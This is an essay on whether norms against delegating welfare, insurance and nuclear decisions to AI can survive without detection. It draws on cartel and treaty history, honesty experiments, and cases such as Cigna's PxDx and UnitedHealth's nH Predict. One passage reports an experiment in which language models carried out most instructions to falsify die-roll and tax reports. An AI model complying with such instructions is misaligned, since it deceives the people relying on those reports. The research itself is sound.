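Large cartels usually had help from a trade association. Swedish brewers spent about a decade in largely unsuccessful talks before they formed a cartel in 1894 with better means of control. A stronger association helped their next cartel, formed in 1906, last 50 years. The number of participating breweries ranged from 23 to 193.

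The figures may also understate the effect of cartel size. Two or three firms can sometimes avoid competing without any explicit agreement, so the easiest cases never appear in the data. High prices also keep weak firms in business, so a cartel's success can increase its membership.

### Outsiders end more cartels than cheats do

Levenstein and Suslow's survey includes case studies of 19 industries with 50 periods of collusion. Secret cheating ended only three of these periods. New competitors ended just over a third, and disputes about the terms ended about a quarter. Other studies attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating and disagreement, but they count the two together.

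Cartels may still need monitoring. Of the 81 international cartels, 80% exchanged information on sales, production or prices, and many tolerated a little cheating. A third had agreed in advance how a member that sold too much would compensate the others, usually by buying some of their output. These cartels were less likely to collapse, which fits the theory that transferring value works better than destroying it. The 19% that retaliated against cheats were more likely to collapse, though retaliation may have been a symptom of deeper disagreements.

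Monitoring a cartel's members does not remove competitors outside it. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. Established insurers that agreed to have people rather than AI decide claims would face a similar threat from a start-up that had never employed claims staff. The agreement could fail even if everyone knew what the start-up was doing.

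### Temptation depends on circumstances

A study of American export cartels found some support for Stigler's idea that large customers tempt members to cheat, but Levenstein and Suslow found no clear effect in their international sample. Large buyers often negotiated discounts from the cartel itself, which gave them less reason to break it up.

Financial distress was a better predictor. An international cartel was more likely to collapse if one member's income did not cover its interest payments, since a firm close to bankruptcy cares more about money now than about profits in five years. Market interest rates had no detectable effect in that sample. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 American cartels, found more breakups when real interest rates were high.

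Firms also consider what they would lose by confessing. When the French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble for fixing vitamin prices, it confessed to a second cartel, in methionine, in return for leniency. A large rival had refused to join that cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

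These findings suggest that the number of actors matters in one way after all, because a larger group is more likely to include a desperate member. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance a year of a budget crisis severe enough to make it breach. The chance of at least one breach that year is 2% with two organisations, 9% with nine and almost 100% with a thousand. A promise that fails at the first breach therefore needs few actors. A norm with thousands of followers has to survive some breaches, which it can do only if the other followers don't treat each one as a reason to stop complying.

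### Two treaties with many members

Most of the world's countries have joined both the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The number of members therefore can't explain why a serious breach of one treaty was discovered much sooner than a serious breach of the other.

The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, from 2010. Countries reported producing almost none. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet from the American ocean and atmosphere agency, explains how scientists discovered that some producers were probably breaking the ban:

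1. Instruments at 12 remote sites should have shown CFC-11 declining faster each year. From 2013 it declined more slowly.
2. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to new emissions in the north.
3. Polluted air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia began to contain more CFC-11.
4. Old foam also leaks the gas, but its leakage rate would have had to double to explain the change.

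The scientists published these findings in May 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise. A campaign group then investigated China's foam industry and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Hebei and Shandong.

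*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019. It attributes the fall to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere, although Chinese inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production. Exposure may not explain the whole fall, because some producers may have stopped before the news broke. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions of related chemicals had fallen one to two years earlier, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase.

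The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, testing and transfer of biological weapons, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland (CISSM, 2013). A British draft had included on-site verification, but CISSM notes that the version negotiated by the United States and the Soviet Union left it out. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme.

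An early warning came in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Boris Yeltsin later admitted as Russian president that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak.

The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. He described a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, that employed several thousand people, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). The programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

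| | CFC-11 | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Ban took effect | 2010 | 1975 |
| Breach began | Emissions rose from 2013 | The programme was already running |
| What exposed it | Measurements of the air | A senior defector |
| Time from breach to exposure | About 5 years | About 14 years |
| What followed | Emissions fell by 2019 | Russia admitted the programme and banned it in 1992, but doubts remain |

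The Soviet case also shows how damaging it can be when nobody can see compliance. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the United States decided in November 1969 to end its offensive programme. But Soviet officials believed that it had continued, and this belief encouraged their own programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Even now, outsiders do not know what happens inside three Russian military facilities. Civilian laboratories are ambiguous too, because much of their equipment and expertise could also serve a weapons programme, and claims software is ambiguous in the same way.

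The two cases differed in who gained from the breach as well as in how easily it could be observed. Foam manufacturers profited from CFC-11, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once the evidence was public. The Soviet government wanted biological weapons for itself. Similarly, a regulator that learned of AI delegation might act faster against a private insurer than a ministry would against benefits offices that were saving it money.

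### Two presidents and the nuclear decision

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is close to a norm against AI delegation, and it involves very few actors. Two governments made it, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

Neither government has a known way to check the other's compliance. Arms-control treaties have counted launchers instead of warheads, but a launcher looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order. The wording also allows AI to detect an attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might accept that recommendation almost automatically.

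The promise may last anyway, because a government would gain so little by breaking it. Leaders have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, and a machine that launched them by mistake could destroy the country that built it. A government would be more tempted to break the promise if it feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they responded. The promise might not hold then, even with few actors and good intentions.

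Governments have been slower to reach a broader agreement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes do not mean that either wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement is too recent to show that such restraint lasts.

### Many users, few suppliers

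Thousands of public bodies and millions of firms could let AI make consequential decisions, but a handful of companies supply the most capable models. Without naming customers, these suppliers could report how many benefit or insurance decisions passed through their systems. Fides, a Swiss company, played a similar role for a European cardboard cartel by collecting members' sales and production reports and sending back combined figures. The AI suppliers' totals might show a general drift towards delegation, though the suppliers would first have to distinguish decisions from advice.

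Suppliers could also agree to refuse certain uses. But organisations can download some models and run them on their own computers, where no supplier sees what they do. Strict rules at the leading companies would make these models more attractive, much as the vitamin cartel's high prices gave Chinese producers a chance to enter the market. Having few suppliers therefore helps monitoring only while their customers have no good alternative.

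### How much does delegation gain?

The more an actor gains from a breach, the higher the detection rate needed to deter it, and AI is quickly becoming more useful. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

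This doesn't mean that the gain from delegating decisions grew sixteenfold. A freelancer's client can judge the finished product by looking at it, while a wrong decision on a disability claim may look as convincing as a right one. The index also leaves out what an organisation would pay for the software, how long staff would need to check its output and who would bear the consequences of its mistakes.

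That last point can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the invented benefits office approves each draft in 20 seconds instead of spending 45 minutes on the file, and its caseworkers would have made no mistakes themselves. Each wrong decision by the software takes staff time in complaints and appeals. The table shows how much time each one can take before delegation stops saving time overall.

| Share of decisions the software gets right | Highest cost per mistake at which the office still saves time |
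|---|---|
| 2.5% | 46 minutes |
| 41.3% | 76 minutes |
| 95% | 15 hours |
| 99% | 74 hours |

The first two rows use the index's scores only as an illustration, since nobody has shown that they match accuracy on benefit claims. The office's incentive changes much less between those rows than it does over the last few percentage points of accuracy. If wrongly refused claimants rarely appeal, even bad software can save the office time, because the claimants bear the harm from its errors. The office can therefore be strongly tempted to delegate long before AI is good at the job.

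The gain also depends on how many decisions an organisation makes. A president would save almost no staff time by delegating control of nuclear weapons, whereas the benefits office would save nearly 300 hours a week by delegating its decisions. People would give up much less to keep a norm limited to rare and grave decisions, but that norm would leave out most of the decisions that affect someone's income or health.

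## Can a norm last when nobody can see it broken?

In the formulas for repeated games, an actor who runs no risk of detection always breaches, however small the gain. People often comply anyway, even in experiments designed so that nobody can catch them.

### Rolling a die in private

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die where nobody else could see it and report the first result. Students were paid the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a 6 paid nothing. The researchers could not tell whether any particular student had lied, but they knew honest reports would contain each number about equally often.

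Among 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a 5 and only 6.4% reported a 6. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so these students were presumably honest. Since honest students roll a 6 only one time in six, about 39% of the students must have been honest. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would have reported a 5 whatever they rolled. Another 27% reported a 4, far more than chance would produce, so others told smaller lies. On average, the students took about 41% of the extra money they could have gained by lying.

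*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the possible gain from lying, and they remained about as honest when the payoff was 500 times larger. However, *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), a review that also covers other cheating tasks, found that both the size of the reward and harm to others matter.

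People may have internalised the norm, so they feel bad about lying even when nobody will know. Or they may want to see themselves as honest, which a small lie threatens less than a big one. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. A student might therefore report a 4 because a 5 looks suspicious. But the Zurich students behaved much the same when they took their winnings from an envelope and dropped the rest, sealed, into a box, so that nobody could link a claim to a person. They may have been trying to hide their lies partly from themselves.

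Conscience fits into the earlier formula as a cost, m, that an actor feels after each breach. Without false alarms, the promise then holds if

g ≤ m + d · q · (c − p) / (1 − d)

For the benefits offices, the last term is 36 times the detection rate. A manager whose m is 3 will turn down a gain of 3 even if detection is impossible. If m is 2, the manager will turn it down only if the detection rate is at least about 3%, and if m is zero, the rate must be at least about 8%. Detection therefore matters only when a manager's conscience is weaker than the temptation.

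How long conscience lasts is less certain. When 111 of the Zurich students took part a second time, the share reporting a 4 or 5 rose from 52% to 77%. Honest reports would have produced 33%. Staff in an office that decides 400 claims a week have far more opportunities to get used to breaking the norm.

Honesty is also an old norm that most people learn as children. Few people grew up believing they should not let software decide an insurance claim. The players in Dvorak and colleagues' games seemed to have no norm against delegation, and the people in Zhang and colleagues' survey who felt using AI was cheating had used it anyway.

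### Letting a machine do the lying

Delegation can itself weaken conscience. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Americans earned one cent per point for ten reported die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who chose honesty |
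|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to dishonest | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell most when participants could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Honesty rates were nearly the same whether participants assigned to a program had to use it (in a study of 597 people) or could choose to (in a study of 801, where about half of those offered a program used it). So the pattern doesn't arise merely because dishonest people prefer to delegate.

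The 95% figure is not comparable with the 39% in Zurich, because the rolls appeared on a computer screen and participants did not have full privacy. The 15% figure also understates honesty a little, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

When participants wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to a person and to a machine. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. People and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. People carried out roughly 25–40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models released in 2023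 and 2024 carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. The models complied much less when each instruction ended with an explicit ban on false reports. Newer models may behave differently.

In these experiments, delegating was allowed and the breach was lying. Under a norm against AI delegation, the breach is the delegation itself, but vague goals could excuse it in the same way. A manager who tells staff to clear the backlog by Friday has not told anyone to rubber-stamp, and can avoid asking how they did it. The caseworkers know they are spending 20 seconds on each file. Some may refuse, as many people did in the experiment, but no caseworker can refuse once the software decides alone.

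An organisation that wants to rely on conscience should therefore make people say exactly what they are doing. A manager who has to state how many files a caseworker read in full must either tell the truth or invent a number. Inventing a number is harder on the conscience than setting a target and not asking how it was met.

### When fines and controls backfire

Trying to enforce a norm can also reduce m. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price* summarises a study that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. Six of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but came to see the fine as the price of extra care.

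Something similar could happen to the benefits offices. Suppose inspections raise the detection rate from zero to 5%, which adds 1.8 points of deterrence. If the offices resent the inspections and m falls from 3 to 1, total deterrence drops from 3 to 2.8, and a gain of 3 becomes worth taking.

However, ten day-care centres in one city are a small sample. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that the original data were weekly averages for each centre. These averages cannot show whether many parents came a little later or a few came much later.

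A laboratory study by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found that control can backfire even without a fine. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) describes the game. One player, the agent, has 120 units and chooses how many to give to another, the principal, who receives double. Beforehand, the principal may force the agent to give at least 10. In the original study, so many agents gave less when controlled that principals lost more from control than they gained.

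Later studies found a weaker effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer called their replication unsuccessful, though they too found hidden costs of control. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 students. Some agents again gave less when principals controlled them, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of control.

None of these studies tested what happens when a breach becomes easier to see. The day-care staff already knew which parents were late, and Falk and Kosfeld's principals set a minimum rather than inspecting. The community monitoring trials come closer. In those trials, people used less of the resource, but their own norms showed no consistent change.

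The type of penalty probably matters more than the monitoring. Castellón's fines were small too, but they came with neighbours' disapproval and the threat of heavier penalties. A regulator that charged insurers a flat fee for every claim they secretly let software decide would be closer to the day-care centres, and some insurers would pay the fee and carry on.

### What ignorance protects

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz made a more fundamental objection to exposing breaches. Popitz (1968), in *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the preventive effect of ignorance"), argued that norms survive partly because most breaches stay hidden. Opp, in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*, sets out the reasoning:

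1. People accept a norm and believe that others rarely break it.
2. Because breaches seem rare, there is little need to punish anyone.
3. Credible evidence then shows that breaches are common.
4. More people break the norm, fewer accept it, and the cost of punishing breaches rises.

Popitz thought that a society that uncovered every breach would ruin its own norms. Alfred Kinsey's reports on sexual behaviour are a standard example, because they changed norms by revealing how many people were already breaking them.

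Experiments confirm that breaches can spread when people learn of them. In *"The Preventive Effect of Ignorance" on the Compliance with Social Norms*, Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut had 466 people report two private die rolls. Between the rolls, some saw what other participants had reported. The average amount they claimed then rose by about a quarter of a franc, while the average for people who saw nothing fell by about as much. *Lifting the veil of ignorance* explains that nobody risked punishment, so a reduced fear of getting caught cannot explain the difference.

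*Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing others break a norm can weaken compliance over time. In the experiment, 842 students could give money to a charity or take money from it over 20 rounds. A separate survey had confirmed that people considered taking wrong. Donations stayed stable across the rounds among students who could not see what others did, so the norm lasted without observation. Students who could see one another's choices donated about 20% less. They gave less after seeing others take, but did not give more after seeing others give.

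Popitz assumed that people underestimate how often others break a norm. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, tested what happens when people overestimate it. In groups of ten, 240 people repeatedly rolled a die and reported the results. Some estimated what the others had claimed, and some then saw the true figures. The table shows the estimated share of liars.

| Belief about the others | Did not see the true figures | Saw the true figures |
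|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their lying | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Overestimated their lying | 56.3% | 21.8% |

At these rates, publishing the true figures would reduce lying overall if more than about 27% of people had overestimated how common lying was. But Rauhut grouped people by their beliefs in each round, even after they had seen figures from earlier rounds. Those who still overestimated lying may have been unusual, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of information. Across all participants, those who saw the figures lied slightly more, but the difference was not statistically clear.

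A more basic reply to Popitz is that ignorance of breaches does more to preserve people's belief in a norm than to preserve their compliance with it. Suppose 100 offices promise to leave decisions to caseworkers, and 61 secretly let software decide, in line with the share of Zurich students who were not honest. The other 39 may keep the promise for years because they think everyone else does. The norm would then survive even though software decides claimants' cases at 61 offices.

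### When exposure strengthens a norm

Exposure can make breaches seem more or less common than people had assumed. Offices that have heard rumours of widespread delegation may be relieved to learn that an audit of 100 offices found only three breaches. An auditor who publishes only the three scandals leaves out the more reassuring result, that the audit found no breach at the other 97 offices. Publishing is riskier if the audit finds 60 breaches, because the remaining offices learn that they are in the minority.

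Whether a norm lasts also depends on how people respond to breaches. Participants in the die-roll experiments learned that others had gained by lying, and nobody did anything about it. When scientists exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, Chinese authorities strengthened enforcement and emissions fell. A regulator can similarly act against a few offices, but if it finds that most of them have broken the rule, it may lack the staff or political support to pursue them.

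A shared identity may also limit the damage. In another version of Bicchieri and colleagues' experiment, students who saw one another's choices also learned whether others in their group had correctly answered a question about baseball. Their donations were no longer clearly lower than those of students who couldn't see others' choices, because good examples influenced people as well as bad ones. Caseworkers have much more in common than these students did, so colleagues who still read their files might influence them too. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge, though, that they did not rule out that simply showing people extra information had an effect.

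Opp argues that the outcome also depends on how useful people think the norm is. He expects fare-dodging to spread if passengers learn that it is common. But he argues that the norm against sexual abuse grew stronger after evidence emerged in 2009 and 2010 that abuse by clergy was much more widespread than people had thought, because people saw how much harm it had done. These are illustrations rather than measurements, but they suggest that two exposures of AI delegation could have opposite effects. People would have a reason to insist on human decisions if they learned that software had wrongly refused thousands of disability claims. But if it emerged that software had for years decided claims faster than caseworkers and just as fairly, other offices may conclude that the promise to have humans decide was never worth keeping.

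## How did hidden automated decisions in welfare and insurance come to light?

Several insurers and government agencies have used software to decide people's cases without their knowledge, and journalists, lawyers or officials later found out. Most of this software was much simpler than today's AI, and some of it only compared codes or averaged incomes. But someone who receives a refusal cannot see whether a list of codes or a neural network produced it, so these cases give some idea of what exposes hidden delegation and how long that takes.

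### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill because it did not consider the test medically necessary. A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. Van Terheyden found the wording vague and suspected that the doctor had taken little care over his case. He lost an appeal to Cigna, then won one before an outside reviewer seven months after the test. His bill was paid, but he did not learn from the appeals how Cigna had made its decision.

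The explanation came from ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated Cigna together with The Capitol Forum and published the results in March 2023. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which worked in three steps:

1. Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures that it accepted for particular illnesses.
2. A program compared claims with the list and picked out those that did not match.
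3. A Cigna doctor rejected the mismatches in batches with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files.

A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 claims took about 10 seconds. By that account, the system is a clear example of rubber-stamping, though the list it used involved no AI.

A conventional refusal, with checks by a nurse and a doctor, could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to look for savings, led the team that built the new system, PxDx. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test for which it had been paying every claim. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it went on to add the test. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people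 would appeal a PxDx refusal.

The most damaging evidence was a set of spreadsheets that Cigna kept to track its doctors' work. Each month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, and one doctor alone denied 121,000. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to keep nearly 80 doctors busy full-time for those two months.

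Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to answer further questions. A former executive objected that Cigna was already paying these claims before it introduced the system. Some executives had wondered whether such fast refusals were legal, and according to one of them, Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. So quite a few people inside the company knew about PxDx, but the public heard nothing about its speed for more than a decade.

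### A letter that named the system

Six customers have sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025) let three of them proceed with the central claim. Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the court rejected the argument that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage the court had to assume the customers' account of PxDx was true, so it has not yet found that the system worked as they describe.

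The other three customers could not show that PxDx had handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that Cigna had sent these customers no such letter. The customers replied that Cigna routinely conceals its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The court dismissed their legal claims about the system but let them try again. It also dismissed all six customers' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to the money.

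In 2016, Randall Rentsch received a refusal letter indicating that PxDx had processed his insurance claim, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only when he read ProPublica's article seven years later. The court held that two of his legal claims were too late because the letter had given him enough information. It allowed a third, which depended on when he actually knew. The name of a system means little to someone who has never heard how it works, so Rentsch had part of the evidence for years without being able to use it.

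By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Only two of the original customers, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, remained as named plaintiffs. They planned to ask the court in October to let them represent other customers, and the court had set a trial for November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut was using the same witnesses. A few spreadsheets were enough to embarrass Cigna, but legal proof may take more than four years from the first news report.

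### Payment stops on the 17th day

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over software called nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient who has just left hospital will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with similar earlier patients. It belongs to naviHealth, which began managing this kind of care in July 2019 for some UnitedHealth plans that are private versions of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. naviHealth became part of UnitedHealth the next year.

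The first clue came in November 2022, when a source who ran nursing homes spoke to Bob Herman, a reporter at the medical news site STAT (Weissmann, 2024, *Attack of the Medicare Machines*). While complaining about unpaid bills, the source mentioned in passing that insurers were attributing their refusals to pay to an algorithm, which might allow a patient only 17 days of care.

Herman and his colleague Casey Ross published their first article in March 2023. An excerpt in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* describes an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day.

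The article prompted current and former naviHealth employees to send the reporters memos, emails and training materials. These included performance goals that required staff to keep their patients' total time in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 goal, if the program predicted 10 days for each of 10 patients, an employee could let them stay for at most 101 days in total. Employees told STAT that before UnitedHealth bought the company, they had treated the prediction as a first guess and used their own judgment. If they are right, managers turned the prediction from advice into something close to a decision by changing a target, without having to change the software.

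UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care, but that only its roughly 122 doctors can refuse it, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the program to help choose when to review each patient, although the company says they make the final decision using their clinical judgment.

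STAT found that naviHealth had told coordinators to time coverage reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the algorithm projected, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). A doctor could therefore make every refusal personally while the software determined when the doctor considered each case. The timing matters because a patient reviewed on day 17 has more chances to lose coverage than one reviewed on day 30.

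### What the 90% figure covers

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. They base this figure on their belief that more than 90% of the refusals patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.

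If patients appealed 0.2% of refusals and won 90% of those appeals, then out of 100,000 refusals they would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0.18% to almost 100%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company denies the allegation and adds that the 90% figure seems to describe the whole market rather than its own plans.

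Senate investigators had better data because they could obtain insurers' internal documents. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2022 UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused advance approval for care after a hospital stay about three times as often as for care in general. The investigators also found that its refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its algorithm, and the refusal rate alone cannot establish which of them caused the increase.

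In the same order, from March 2026, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over records about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company rewarded coordinators, and what its internal AI review board thought. Some of these records go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after UnitedHealth began using the software. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. As of September 2026, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict determined the outcome of anyone's claim, or on whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients.

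The judge dismissed most of the original claims in this case but kept those based on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. Cigna's customers rely on similar wording. A written promise that humans will decide can give people who suspect a breach the right to demand internal records, though it does not make delegation easier to notice.

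### When the computer finds a debt

Welfare agencies have used software to demand money from people as well as to deny them benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2015 and moved online a year later, looked for people who had earned more than they reported to the welfare agency. The tax office had records of their yearly income, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Unless they supplied better evidence, the system estimated their fortnightly earnings by dividing the yearly figure by 26.

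For example, a person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and claim benefits for the rest of the financial year. The system used arithmetic rather than AI. It would spread those earnings evenly across the year, counting A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and calculate that they owed money.

Anyone with old payslips could spot the mistake, and by December 2016 so many people were complaining that the national press reported on it. Establishing that the method was unlawful took far longer. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings and the government did not appeal, so other recipients could not learn of them.

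The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case about a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, about the legality of averaging.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a worker's claim conflicted with an employer's records, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account the worker no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount.

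A trade union and several workers sued in April 2015. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Unlike the 90% in the UnitedHealth case, the 93% covers every finding reviewed, whether or not the person had appealed. MiDAS also followed fixed rules rather than learning from data.

Both schemes attracted public criticism within about 18 months, much sooner than Cigna's PxDx. People find it hard to ignore a demand for thousands of dollars, and those who have done nothing wrong will ask where it came from. Cigna's refusals mostly concerned bills of a few hundred dollars, which many patients paid.

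### Dutch risk scores

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had cheated on childcare benefits, and ordered many of them to repay years of support. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families in August 2017, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL kept investigating. The role of software became clear in July 2020, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the tax authority had used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer checks, and that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority had used the model since 2013.

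This was at most partial delegation, because officials checked the applications the model selected and strict laws caused much of the harm. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials did not learn why an application had received a high score. They therefore had little basis to disagree with the model, and the parents had no reason to suspect that a model existed.

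The existence of another Dutch system, SyRI, was public from the start because a 2014 law authorised it. SyRI combined government records to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model secret and did not tell people when the system flagged them. Civil-society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The judges never saw the model, so they could not tell whether it was a simple set of rules or something more complex. Their ruling shows that a court can treat secrecy as a reason to rule against an organisation, without proof of what is being hidden.

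From 2017, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. It suspended the system in 2021, the year the city's own Court of Audit criticised it. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, worked with the magazine WIRED and Dutch reporters to obtain the model itself and its training data through freedom-of-information requests.

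*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) tested the model on imaginary recipients, changing one characteristic at a time. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to receive higher scores. The reconstruction revealed much more about the model than about delegation, because it could not show how often the city's investigators disagreed with a score.

### Why these secrets came out

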